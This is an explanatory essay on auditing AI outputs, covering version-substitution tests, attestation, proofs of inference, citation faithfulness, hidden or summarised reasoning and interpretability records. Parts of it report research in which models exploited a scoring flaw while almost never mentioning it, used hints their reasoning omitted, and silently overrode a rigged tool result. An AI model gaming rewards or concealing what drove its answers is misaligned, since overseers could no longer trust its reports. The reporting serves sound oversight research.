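The result most relevant to model versions is that the test detected substitution by the previous release, as run by its own developer, no more than 7% of the time, even with 400 requests and a quarter of the answers replaced. Older tests generally did worse. On short answers with 10% replaced, the test by Gao and colleagues and another based on ranking tokens never detected the substitution.

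Mei and colleagues' test also needs the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on Claude or GPT models. For these, an auditor can compare new answers with ones saved earlier from the same API, as Gao and colleagues also suggest. This can show that a model has changed, but not which version came before or after. All of these tests need a batch of answers, so the hotel's lawyer couldn't use them to find out which model wrote a single summary a year ago.

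### Attestation by the hardware

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains how some processors can provide evidence of which software they run. The chip keeps the program and its data in encrypted memory that the machine's operator can't read, and signs a measurement of the software at launch. A customer can check the signature against the chip maker's key and compare the measurement with the expected value. To identify a model version, the measured software would also have to check that it had loaded a particular set of weights.

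*From Models to Services* (2026) reports that attestation adds less than 7% overhead for most requests on Nvidia's Hopper chips, and close to none for larger models. Apple already combines attestation with published copies of its server software. But customers can't turn attestation on themselves, so they can use it only if the provider agrees.

Attestation requires trusting the chip maker instead of the provider. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) notes that designers accepted weaker protection against physical attacks in return for speed. This is a problem when the provider under suspicion owns the building that houses the machines. Song adds that the method does not extend to Google's TPU chips or Amazon's Trainium chips. Anthropic runs Claude on both, as well as on Nvidia chips, so it could attest only some of its answers this way.

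Attestation would not necessarily have exposed the 2025 faults either, because the servers were running the software Anthropic had installed, and the faults were in that software.

### Proofs of inference

With a cryptographic proof, the customer does not have to trust the provider or the chip maker. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* introduced a prototype, FlashProve. The provider first publishes a commitment that fixes one model without revealing its weights. It can then attach to each answer a proof that this model produced it.

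Anyone could store the proof with the answer and check it years later, but making one takes a lot of computing time. According to Song, proving takes 71 to 93 times as long on each chip as the model's first step, reading the prompt. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives a similar range, 70 to 95. *Sable* (2026), a paper on a rival system, notes that FlashProve works with 1,024 tokens of text, or roughly 770 words. Many contracts are longer than that.

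Song also objects that FlashProve proves a calculation in whole numbers, whereas real servers use rounded decimals. Over a long text the two can drift apart, and an honest provider would then be unable to produce a proof. His own system, FlashProve-Next, leaves the server's calculation as it is and checks random samples of it. If a share $\sigma$ of the work is bad, the chance that $k$ samples all miss it is

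$$(1-\sigma)^k$$

A dishonest provider could keep trying until the samples missed the bad work, so Song makes the chance of a miss extremely small. If half the work is bad, 105 samples in each of three groups are enough. Catching a provider that cheats on a tenth of the work takes 691 samples per group, and producing the proof requires about 6.6 times as much computation.

By default, the system is guaranteed to catch only providers that cheat on at least half the work or half the tokens. That should expose a provider that sends whole requests to a cheaper model, but one that changed "90" to "30" in the hotel's summary before making the proof would be far below that threshold. The system is also at an early stage. One proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, tiny by current standards, took seven and a half minutes on a graphics processor.

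Song's commitment covers hidden system prompts as well as weights. If OpenAI had used such a system in April 2025, changing the system prompt that Sunday would have required a new commitment, and users could have seen that something had changed.

### After a model version retires

Northstar's investigation ends with a run on the March version, which is possible only if the provider still offers it. Providers withdraw old versions. Microsoft, for example, documents stages from preview to retirement and expects customers to test and move to a replacement. Once a version is retired, its number on a receipt identifies a model that the customer can no longer run.

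One rerun proves little because models generate text partly at random, so Northstar would need to repeat the request many times on both versions. If the March version included the exception in 19 of 20 attempts and the April version in only 8, the company would have good evidence that the update caused the mistake. Once the March version is retired, Northstar can run the request only on the April version. It may still have the March version's answers from its original tests, but those concern other contracts.

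If the provider kept the weights, it could run the test itself, but the customer would have to trust the result. Models with public weights are safer in this respect because anyone can keep a copy. A customer of a closed model can at least save a few hundred answers to standard prompts before the model is retired. An auditor could later use those answers, with Gao and colleagues' method, to test whether the replacement behaves differently in general, but not whether the old version would have missed a particular clause.

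Disputes over contracts can begin years after someone relied on a summary. A vendor that sells summaries to lawyers should therefore rerun its difficult cases before each model version is retired and keep the answers with the receipts. The hotel's vendor deletes its logs after six months, so it might not have the name of the retired version.

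## Citations and reasoning shown with a chatbot's answer

Receipts and logs mostly stay with the companies that run a model. Chatbot users often see two other records: links to sources and a short account of the model's reasoning.

In an invented example, a transport planner asks a chatbot how a ferry company did last year. The chatbot searches the web and writes three sentences, each with a numbered link:

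| Sentence | Link |
|---|---|
| The company carried 2.1 million passengers in 2025. | 1: the company's statistics page |
| That was 8% fewer than in 2024. | 2: a local newspaper article |
| The main cause was the closure of its northern route. | 3: an encyclopedia article about the company |

A grey line above the answer reads "Compared the company's annual reports and looked for causes of the decline." The planner pastes the answer into a report for her council. The links survive if she keeps the formatting, but pasting as plain text may leave only the citation numbers, which a reader could easily mistake for the report's own footnotes. The grey line stays in the chat window because it isn't part of the answer.

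### How a chatbot attaches a citation

Chatbots with web search generally use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds documents and adds them to the model's input before the model answers. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, describe several ways to add citations. In one, the model answers from memory and software then looks for pages that agree. In another, the model answers with the retrieved documents in its input, but a separate search supplies the citations later. Both designs choose sources after the answer is written, so the citations can't show what the model relied on. In the third, the model writes the citations itself as part of the answer.

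The third design at least allows an honest citation, but the chatbot still generates the citation number the same way it generates the sentence before it. In the loan demonstrator, by contrast, software recorded which files a program had used.

The model may also have seen very little of the page. A search tool returns a list of results with short extracts, and the model can then open pages or answer straight away. In *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models, with its own web search. In 53.6% of the cases where it searched, it opened no pages. The model could therefore have seen only two lines of the newspaper article that the planner's link leads to.

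### Supporting a claim and producing it

A source supports a claim if the claim follows from what the source says. For a citation to be faithful, Wallat and colleagues also require that the model retrieved the source and that the source had a causal effect on the claim.

They give the example of a model that is asked for the capital of Germany and receives two documents. One states that Berlin is the capital, and the other praises Berlin's nightlife. Citing the nightlife document would be an obvious mistake. Citing the first document would be correct, but the model very probably learned the answer in training, and its output would look the same whether or not it had used the document.

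If the planner only wants to know whether 2.1 million is right, she needs a source that supports it, and she can check that by opening the page. Faithfulness matters more to someone investigating a mistake. If the model took the cause of the decline from memory, correcting the encyclopedia article won't correct the next answer. Faithfulness also matters when support is hard to judge, as with long legal or medical documents. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) cites an audit in which up to 90% of medical answers lacked full support from their sources, and few patients could have discovered that themselves.

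### Four words that moved a citation

Wallat and colleagues call it post-rationalisation when a model answers first and finds a source afterwards. They tested for it in Command R+, a model Cohere trained to give cited answers. They took a short phrase from a cited statement, pasted it into a different document, and asked the same question again. The model cited the altered document in 12% of cases when it was random, 57% when it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% when the first answer had cited it for something else.

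Some of those citations might have appeared without the pasted phrase. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, therefore ran the test with and without it and subtracted:

$$\text{effect}=P(\text{cite}\mid\text{phrase pasted})-P(\text{cite}\mid\text{no phrase})$$

The correction matters most for documents that the first answer had already cited. The model they tested cited these documents 100% of the time without the phrase, because the researchers had selected them for that reason, and 79% to 90% of the time with it, counting a citation anywhere in the new answer. The 79% to 90% looks terrible only on its own. Wallat and colleagues' 55% is somewhat suspect for the same reason.

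Adding a few words to a relevant document that the model had not cited sometimes made the model cite it. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in a Batman film and cited an article about him. Khan and Bhuyan then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon's summary, although the article about Ledger was still in its input. Such additions moved 145 of 1,123 citations (about 13%) on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, but only 2.9% on a set based on other web pages.

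Khan and Bhuyan conclude that roughly one citation in seven on the Wikipedia questions is unfaithful. I read the figure more narrowly, as the share of citations that a few matching words can redirect. The model may have used the article about Ledger and then attached the wrong citation number, which is a mistake but different from answering from memory. The model was also small, with 7 billion parameters, so the rate for a large commercial chatbot could be quite different.

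They also tested three versions of the model that other researchers had trained to search by rewarding correct answers. None cited much more faithfully, and one did slightly worse. The experiment would probably have detected a change of seven percentage points. Developers who want faithful citations will apparently have to reward them directly. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) warns that if models choose citations by shallow cues, such as a name that appears in both the question and the document, readers get only an illusion of verifiability.

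### The Tow Center and EBU tests

Audits of commercial chatbots mostly measure whether the cited sources support the answers, because outsiders can check that. In February 2025 the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University took ten articles from each of 20 publishers and gave an excerpt from each article to eight AI search tools. It asked the tools for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, in the Columbia Journalism Review, reports that the tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly. The error rate ranged from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of the 200 articles and signalled doubt only 15 times.

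Many links were also broken. Of Grok 3's 200 answers, 154 cited addresses that led to an error page. The premium tools got more answers right than the free ones but also more wrong, because they declined less often. The task was artificial, since few people paste in a paragraph and ask where it came from, and the Tow Center ran each query only once. But it chose excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article among the first three results.

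A larger study came closer to ordinary use. For EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC had 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 common questions, such as "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?", to the free versions of four assistants. Journalists rated 2,709 answers from May and June 2025. They found at least one significant problem in 45%, and a significant problem with sources in 31%:

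| Assistant | Significant problem with sources | Any significant problem |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 72% | 76% |
| ChatGPT | 24% | 36% |
| Copilot | 15% | 37% |
| Perplexity | 15% | 30% |

Gemini gave no link to a specific page in 42% of its answers. In 54%, it credited a broadcaster or other source without a matching link. The EBU thinks the wording of the test may have contributed to this, because each question began by asking Gemini to use that broadcaster's sources where possible. The raters also worked for the broadcasters, which have a stake in how chatbots credit them.

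Readers could easily miss other faults. The Finnish broadcaster Yle used the phrase "ceremonial citations" for references that give an impression of research but don't support the claim. Perplexity listed nine pages from the Belgian broadcaster VRT under an answer about the Gulf of Mexico but used only three. One of the unused pages was a 2012 article about mumps.

### Newer results from 2026

The EBU does not seem to have repeated the study in 2026. In July it was still citing the 2025 figures, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). The closest thing to a trend is in the BBC's share of the data, where the proportion of answers with significant problems fell from 51% in its first study to 37% in the second.

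Two other tests focused on the accuracy of the answers. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked six chatbots 2,100 questions about each day's BBC news over two weeks in February, and the best scored over 90% on multiple choice. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that Forum AI found a factual error in nearly 36% of four chatbots' answers about elections. The results probably differ in large part because a multiple-choice test lists the right answer among the options, while election questions are open to dispute.

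Walters and colleagues also checked whether cited pages contradicted the answers, using 225 facts that had changed after the models' training ended, such as a footballer's club or a line on a drug label. When Luna used its own search, the cited page contradicted 2.6% of its graded answers. This figure isn't comparable with the EBU's 31%, which also counts missing links and pages that don't mention the claim.

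Models seem to give fewer outdated answers when they open a page instead of relying on search snippets. Across seven model set-ups that all received the same search results, 6.4% of answers based only on snippets were out of date, compared with 1.3% of those that cited a page the model had opened. Question difficulty might explain some of the gap, so the researchers also put the right page directly into the prompt. Gemma 4 31B endorsed an outdated claim about a sports player in 14 of 50 cases when it had to find the page itself, and in none when the page was in the prompt. Qwen3 8B, a smaller model, still did so in 8 of 49 cases with the page in the prompt.

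When the models gave an outdated answer to a question that asked for a source, the cited page contradicted the answer in 27 of 33 cases, so readers who clicked through could have seen the mistake. But Reeves (2026) reports in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links.

### Pages that change after the answer

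Following a chatbot's citation does not always reveal an error. In August 2026, Walters and colleagues asked Luna to check the claim that Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. Luna ran one search, received 18 results, opened none, and replied that the claim was accurate, citing PayPal's own website. But Enrique Lores had taken over on March 1. The citation led to an old article on the site, so a reader who followed it would probably have become more confident in the wrong name.

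Like a model alias, a web address can stay the same while the content behind it changes. Suppose the ferry company revises its passenger total to 2.0 million in the autumn. A councillor who follows the planner's first link will find a number that differs from the report, and will reasonably suspect that the chatbot or the planner made a mistake. A page can also be right while the chatbot's answer is wrong, if someone corrects the page after the chatbot has repeated its error.

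Readers can't tell from a dead link alone whether the publisher deleted the page or the chatbot made up the address. The Norwegian broadcaster NRK complained that invented links to its site could make readers think it had quietly removed articles on sensitive subjects.

Asking a chatbot the same question again is weak evidence of what happened the first time, even if the model hasn't changed. IPPR (2026), a British think tank, found that the sources AI tools use can change overnight. Investigators need the text that the model received, with its web address and the time it was retrieved. Walters and colleagues kept such a record for their own experiment by saving ten search results for each question and archiving the pages. A hash would let someone check later that an archived copy matches the original page, but the page can't be recovered from the hash.

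Developers who build on a model through its API can keep part of this record. OpenAI lets them request the sources of a web search and the results of a search through uploaded files. Both are optional, so a vendor that didn't request them may have nothing to show an auditor. A list of web addresses would also leave out what the pages said at the time of the search.

### OLMoTrace and the text a model learned from

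When an answer comes from the model's memory, no retrieved page can be its true source. The origin, if it has one, lies in the training data. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, present a tool from the Allen Institute for AI that searches trillions of tokens of training text for passages that match a model's output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, sets out the steps:

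1. The software splits the output into tokens.
2. Starting from each word, it finds the longest run of tokens that also appears somewhere in the training text.
3. It adjusts the ends of each run so that none cuts a word in half.
4. It discards any run that lies inside a longer one.

Reading through all the training text would make the second step far too slow, so the software uses a suffix array, a list of every position in the text, sorted by the words that follow. It checks the middle of the list, determines which half would contain the phrase, and repeats the process on that half. A trillion positions need about 40 halvings, because $2^{40}$ is about 1.1 trillion.

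In the survey's example, a model writes a short biography of Celine Dion. The phrases that match its training documents include one about the start of her career, "when she won the 1988", and another that begins with the Eurovision Song Contest. A reader can open those documents and check whether they are reliable.

A match shows that the model's training data contained the phrase, but not that the matched document caused the answer. A common phrase may appear in thousands of places, and the model may have learned the fact from a page with different wording. The tool also misses anything the model has rephrased. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on code with renamed variables. Each new name broke up a match, and on passages longer than 15 tokens the tool was much worse than a rival method at ranking the true source near the top.

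The main obstacle is access to training data. OLMoTrace needs a model's complete training text, not just its weights, and the Allen Institute can offer the tool because it publishes the data behind its OLMo models. The companies behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini don't publish their training data, partly because the people who wrote much of it dispute its use. These companies could run a similar tool themselves and show readers the matches, but readers would have to trust that the search was complete.

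Dates give a rough substitute. A model can't have memorised a fact newer than its training data, but it might have guessed it. Without search, Luna correctly answered 24 of 103 questions about facts that had changed since its training. The ferry company's total for 2025 is probably too recent to have been memorised and too specific to have been guessed, so the first sentence very likely came from something the chatbot retrieved. The closure of the northern route may be old enough to be in the model's training data.

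### Full, summarised and encrypted reasoning

Many current models write out a long chain of intermediate steps, often called a chain of thought, before they answer. What the customer receives of it depends on the provider and the model:

| What the customer receives | Example | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| The full text | OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss; Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anyone who has the output |
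| A summary | OpenAI's hosted models; Claude 4 models | Anyone who has the output |
| An encrypted copy | A field in Claude's responses; an option in OpenAI's API | Only the provider |

Providers have come to show less of their models' reasoning over time. Amazon Web Services' *Differences in thinking across model versions* says that Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, while the Claude 4 models return a summary. Anthropic's *Building with extended thinking* says that Claude Mythos Preview returns no readable reasoning unless the developer asks for a summary. OpenAI shows the raw reasoning for gpt-oss, which people can run on their own machines, but *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* says the company won't do so for its hosted models for now.

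According to the Chinese edition of Anthropic's guide, *使用擴展思考進行構建*, one model does the reasoning and another writes the summary, which the first model never receives. The planner's grey line could therefore be wrong because either the reasoning or the summary was misleading.

Anthropic puts the encrypted copy of the reasoning in a field called "signature". The name is confusing because a digital signature is something outsiders can check. AWS's *Thinking encryption* explains that the field lets the API verify that Claude produced the reasoning when a customer sends it back in a later request. In *The text in Claude Code's "Extended Thinking" output is not authentic*, McCanna describes looking for the model's reasoning in logs on his own computer and finding a 600-character signature and no text. His title is a little harsh, since the documentation openly calls the displayed text a summary.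 But he couldn't read the record on his own computer because Anthropic keeps the key.

The reasoning also can't move to another provider, which wouldn't have the key to decrypt it. If the planner's employer switches from Claude to an OpenAI model halfway through a project, it can take the questions, the answers and any summaries, because they are ordinary text. But OpenAI can't decrypt Anthropic's block, so its model would have to start without the original reasoning. The same is true of a switch from OpenAI to Claude.

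Customers do learn how much the model reasoned. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* states that the API reports the number of reasoning tokens, from a few hundred to tens of thousands, and charges for them as output. An auditor who saw that the model used 200 reasoning tokens on one contract and 20,000 on another would have some reason to look more closely at the first.

### Hints that models used but did not mention

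Even the full text of a model's reasoning may leave out something that influenced the answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions twice, once without a hint and once with a hint that pointed to a particular answer. The six kinds of hint included a user's remark that a Stanford professor favoured the answer, and data attached to the question that contained the answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers inferred that it had used the hint, after correcting for switches that happen by chance. They then checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint.

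Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time, and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, 39%. Both models displayed their full reasoning, so summarizing can't explain the omissions. Brevity doesn't explain them either, because reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average. In a second experiment, the researchers trained models in settings where a scoring flaw let them earn points for wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw in more than 99% of cases, but in five of the six settings they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

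The hints were very easy to use, which is probably why they were easy to leave out of the written reasoning. A model can pick answer C because a professor likes C without writing anything down, but multiplying two long numbers that way would be much harder. The experiment is therefore better evidence about small nudges than about long calculations. Small nudges are the relevant case for the planner, because a snippet that blames the northern route could have determined the third sentence without appearing in the reasoning.

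The 2026 experiment by Mayne and colleagues was more favourable, finding that models' explanations did help to predict their behaviour. The two results are compatible, since an account can often omit a decisive influence and still be informative on average. But Mayne and colleagues studied explanations that models gave for their answers, which may not match the reasoning that came before the answers. Neither experiment tested the short summaries that most users see.

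A reader can check some of a chatbot's statements about its reasoning against the links it gives. In the EBU study, Gemini introduced one answer as a breakdown "drawing from NPR sources", but none of its 11 links led to NPR, the American broadcaster. The planner could have made the same check. According to the grey line, the chatbot compared annual reports, but none of her three links leads to one.

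### The case for and against showing the full text

OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* gives "for safety" as the reason for showing only summaries of a model's reasoning. The company gave fuller reasons in 2024, when it launched o1, its first reasoning model. It wanted to monitor the raw reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. That works only if nobody has trained the model to make its reasoning presentable, and OpenAI didn't want to show users reasoning that hadn't had such training. It also mentioned competitive advantage. A rival that collected the full reasoning could train its own model on it.

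The argument about monitoring is serious. If customers complained about rude or alarming reasoning, a company would be tempted to train the model not to produce it, and would then lose a useful warning. That is a reason not to show the reasoning to everyone, but a company could still show it to an auditor. Similarly, concern about competitors is a reason not to publish the reasoning, but an investigator bound by confidentiality could still read it.

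An auditor with only the summary can't tell whether a missing fact was absent from the reasoning or dropped by the model that wrote the summary. Suppose the full text shows that the chatbot considered a strike at the ferry company as a cause and rejected it because one snippet mentioned the route first. The council would learn why the third sentence was wrong, and the vendor would know what to fix. The full text is good evidence of any bad influence it mentions, but the hint experiment means that an auditor can't conclude much from finding none.

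Anthropic already makes exceptions for customers who need the full text of Claude 4's reasoning, and tells them to contact its sales team. That suits a large company with a contract better than a council with one disputed report. The Dun & Bradstreet ruling suggests that the provider could instead show the disputed material to an authority or a court, which would decide how much the other side may see.

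Encryption could even help an investigator check the record. If the vendor stores the encrypted block with the answer, the provider can decrypt it later, and the investigator doesn't have to trust either company alone to have kept an honest copy. The provider would have to keep its old keys, perhaps for years after retiring the model, and the vendor would have to save a block it can't use in the meantime.

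### What to store with the ferry answer

The planner and an auditor need different things from the same answer:

| Item | What a reader may infer | What an auditor would need stored |
|---|---|---|
| Link | The page may support the sentence, and opening it will show whether its present version does | The snippet or page text that the model received, with its address, time and hash |
| Order of events | Nothing about whether the model used the page before it wrote the sentence | The full prompt, the log of searches and opened pages, and the exact model version |
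| Reasoning summary | Roughly what the model considered, with possible omissions | The full text, or the encrypted block and a provider willing to decrypt it |

The auditor can test whether a citation was faithful if the prompt was stored and the model version still runs. Wallat and colleagues point out that the model should either change its statement or get it from somewhere else if the relevant information in a cited document changes. The auditor could replace 2.1 million with 3.4 million in the saved copy of the statistics page and run the request 20 times. If most of the new answers give 3.4 million, the model relies on that page. If they still give 2.1 million, the number came from the model's memory or from another document, and the auditor can change the other documents one at a time to check. A route receipt would supply the model version for this test but not the page.

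The planner can't do any of this, but she can do a simpler check. Before she pastes the answer, she can open each link, copy the sentence that supports the claim into her report, and add the date. The first two links would pass. The encyclopedia article gives the month the northern route closed but doesn't mention passenger numbers, so she would have to find the cause of the decline elsewhere.

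## Explanations read from inside a model

A model's written reasoning can leave out something that determined its answer, so researchers in the field of interpretability look for explanations in the model's internal calculations. Most of their findings are about models in general, but a provider could in principle attach such an explanation to a single output.

Suppose the hotel's vendor had stored such a finding with the contract summary, and a year later the lawyer recovered the line "Feature 2142 was active at 7.3." It might be an important clue to why the summary gave 30 days, but she would have no way to use it.

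### Activations and features

Each layer of a language model turns every token into a long list of numbers, called an activation, and passes the list to the next layer. The individual numbers are hard to interpret because many respond to several unrelated subjects.

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that splits an activation into parts that people can name. It computes an activity level for each of thousands of features, sets almost all of them to zero, and tries to rebuild the activation from the rest:

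$$x\approx b+\sum_i f_i\,d_i$$

Here $x$ is the activation, $f_i$ is the activity of feature $i$, and $b$ and $d_i$ are lists of numbers that the autoencoder learned in training. The lawyer's record means that $f_{2142}=7.3$, so the autoencoder added 7.3 times the list $d_{2142}$. Researchers call the full set of features a dictionary. The features start out without labels, so researchers usually label each one by showing a language model some passages in which the feature was active and asking what the passages have in common.

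### Attribution graphs

An active feature may have had no effect on the answer, just as an entry in the loan demonstrator's graph may have had no effect on the decision. An attribution graph is meant to trace these effects. Its points are the words of the prompt, the features, and the possible next words. Each link has a weight that estimates how much one point contributed to another.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6. The testers gave the model an arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and rigged its calculation tool to return 492. Claude answered 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The graph showed that the model had worked out an answer before it called the tool. A feature for numbers ending in 91, from that earlier answer, outweighed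 a feature for numbers ending in 92 on the tool's result. An auditor could have seen from a log of the tool call that the tool and the answer disagreed, but not why.

Many attempts at such a graph fail. Features only approximate the model's activity, so the graphs include "error" points for what the features miss. When Anthropic's researchers substituted features for part of a model, the output matched the original's in about half of cases. In 2025 they reported that the graphs gave them a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. At that rate, a vendor that promised a graph with every summary would have no useful graph for most of them.

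### A record the lawyer could use

The number 2142 is only a position in one dictionary. A dictionary for another layer or model has its own feature 2142, with a different meaning. The 7.3 is hard to interpret without knowing the feature's usual range. If the feature rarely exceeds 8, it was strongly active, but if it often reaches 60, it was barely active. The lawyer also needs to know which word the reading came from, because activity on the "30" would be better evidence than activity on the summary's title.

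The public website Neuronpedia lets researchers search over 50 million features and similar items, and share attribution graphs. Its format for graph files appears in Neuronpedia's *Upload Graph & Feature Details Instructions and Validators*. The table sets it beside an invented record that would answer the lawyer's questions:

| Field | The lawyer's record | Neuronpedia's graph format |
|---|---|---|
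| Model | Name and a hash of the weights | Name required, no field for a hash |
| Layer | 16 | Required |
| Prompt and position | The full prompt, and the token "30" | Required |
| Feature | 2142 | Required |
| Dictionary | Name and a hash | Name optional, no field for a hash |
| Activity | 7.3 | Optional |
| Label | "Notice periods and deadlines" | Required |
| Origin of the label | Labelling model, method, date and test score | No field |
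| Normal range | Active on 1 token in 400, rarely above 9 | Example passages in a separate file |
| Tracing software | Name and version | Optional |
| Digital signature | The vendor's | No field |

The format suits researchers, who can look up the rest in the dictionary. It also allows extra fields, so a vendor could add the missing ones.

Neuronpedia's page for a single feature supplies some of the missing information. For example, the page for feature 5522 in layer 22 of Google's Gemma 3 model gives the label "JSON schema format" (JSON is a common data format). It also identifies the exact dictionary and the model that wrote the label, and shows that the examples came from 238,145 prompts.

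A copy of such a page is much better than a link to it, because labels change. Neuronpedia has regenerated its labels for Google's Gemma dictionaries. One feature of the older Gemma 2 has three labels at once on Neuronpedia, each from a different labelling model: "instances of structured data often used in programming or database schemas", "Json file metadata" and "JSON-like data structures". The labels roughly agree, but metadata is a narrower category than structured data.

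Even the feature's number can mislead. Graph files that use Neuronpedia's own feature pages combine the layer $l$ and the feature's position $i$ into one number:

$$\frac{(l+i)(l+i+1)}{2}+i$$

Feature 2142 in layer 16 therefore appears in the file as 2,331,703. If the vendor's engineer had copied "2142" from the file, it would stand for feature 62 in layer 2. An expert working for the lawyer could look up the wrong feature and find a sensible label without noticing the mistake.

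### Two dictionaries for the same model

Researchers can train many dictionaries for one model, and these often contain different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. They paired each feature in one dictionary with a feature in the other to maximize average similarity, where 1 means two features point in the same direction and 0 means they are unrelated. They counted a feature as shared if comparing encoder weights and comparing decoder weights gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases.

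By this measure, two dictionaries of about 33,000 features for the small model Pythia 160M shared 42% of them. Two dictionaries of 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B shared only 30%. These pairs come from the smaller model:

| Similarity | First dictionary | Second dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 1817: adverbs of frequency, such as "often" | 66: adverbs of frequency |
| 0.75 | 14931: percent signs | 5456: percent signs |
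| 0.10 | 12314: abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations | 6024: characters inside longer words |

An expert with the second dictionary could find the adverb feature under another number, but no good match for the court citation feature. Using more dictionaries helps only a little. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine dictionaries for the same model, about 35% of features still appeared in just one.

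The autoencoder's design also affects how many features dictionaries share. Earlier studies, which used smaller dictionaries and an older design, found that dictionaries for GPT-2 shared more than 90% of their features. Paulo and Belrose also saw more overlap with the older design and with longer training, but less with larger dictionaries. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that good performance does not guarantee overlap.

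A feature that appears in only one dictionary isn't necessarily an error. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) estimated how likely each feature was to reappear in a new dictionary. The stable features carried most of the information that mattered for the model's predictions. The unstable ones had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare details of wording, but they reflected underlying structure that recurred from one dictionary to the next. The lawyer's record should include this estimate, because a stable feature would be much better evidence about the notice period. The vendor should keep a copy of the dictionary whether or not the feature is stable.

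A shared vocabulary might make readings easier to compare. SC Media's *New AI security approach analyzes model internals* (2026) describes GAVEL, a research project that gives shared names, such as "create content" and "personal information", to patterns of internal activity. Security staff could combine these names into rules, for instance to detect phishing. Someone would still have to show that patterns in different models deserve the same name.

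### How accurate the labels are

Paulo and Belrose tested each label on 100 passages in which its feature was active and 100 in which it wasn't. A language model used only the label to predict which passages activated the feature. The average label scored 0.72, compared with about 0.5 for guessing. A quarter of the labels scored below 0.62, and a quarter scored above 0.8.

If mistakes are equally common in passages where the feature is active and passages where it isn't, an average label fails to fit more than a quarter of the passages where its feature is active. The lawyer would be unwise to build a case on the label "notice periods and deadlines" without knowing its score. She should also read some of the example passages, which might show that the feature responds to any number followed by "days".

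EleutherAI, the research group where Paulo and Belrose work, describes a stricter test. If the labels captured everything, a language model could use them to predict all the features' activity. Researchers could then put the predictions back into the original model, and it would behave almost as before. But the autoencoder can't rebuild activations perfectly, so some information is missing before anyone writes a label.

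### Internal activity translated into text

A newer tool skips the dictionary and describes an activation in sentences. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call it a natural language autoencoder. It consists of two networks that both start as copies of the model under study. The first turns an activation into a short text, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from the text alone. Training rewards both for a close match, which they measure as

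$$1-\frac{\text{average squared error}}{\text{variance of the activations}}$$

A score of 0 means doing no better than always guessing the average activation, and 1 is perfect. The finished tools scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

The descriptions have helped researchers find faults. For example, an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions showed that the model had inferred that the user's first language was Russian well before it replied. This led the researchers to training data in which someone had translated the questions but not the answers into English. The researchers also tested whether a description reflected something the model used. While Claude was writing a couplet, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, rebuilt the activation from the edited text and steered the model towards it. The poem then rhymed with "mouse" or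 "house" about half the time.

But the descriptions also contain many false statements, and further training didn't reduce them. For Opus 4.6, about 64% of statements about a text's theme were accurate, compared with 24% of those about specific details. One description of a passage on Korean history named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. This pattern of errors is bad for the hotel's lawyer, because a description might be right that the model was processing a notice period but give the period as 60 days, which appears in neither the contract nor the amendment. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise readers to look for themes and to put more trust in statements that recur over several tokens.

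A sentence is easier to pass on than a feature number, which also makes it more dangerous. The lawyer would know she didn't understand "feature 2142", but she might believe "the model is recalling a 60-day notice period".

Each activation takes about 500 tokens to describe, which limits how much of an output anyone can read this way. A 300-token summary would need 150,000 tokens of description. Anthropic's researchers therefore read only a sample of tokens from long texts, which can miss things. In one safety test, Claude openly wrote that it suspected a test, but descriptions of 50 random tokens often did not reveal this. A record that reports nothing suspicious should therefore list the tokens it covers.

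Records also need to include the reading tool's version. The Jacobian lens, another of Anthropic's methods, lists concepts that a model represents in its middle layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, introduce a successor that filters out noisy data and more reliably finds the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. An auditor who applied both versions to the same activation could get different lists.

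### Readings after fine-tuning

Companies often fine-tune a model, which means training it further for a particular purpose. The hotel's vendor might fine-tune an open model on thousands of contracts. The vendor would save money by reusing a dictionary or text tool made for the original model, but that tool may miss concepts in the fine-tuned one.
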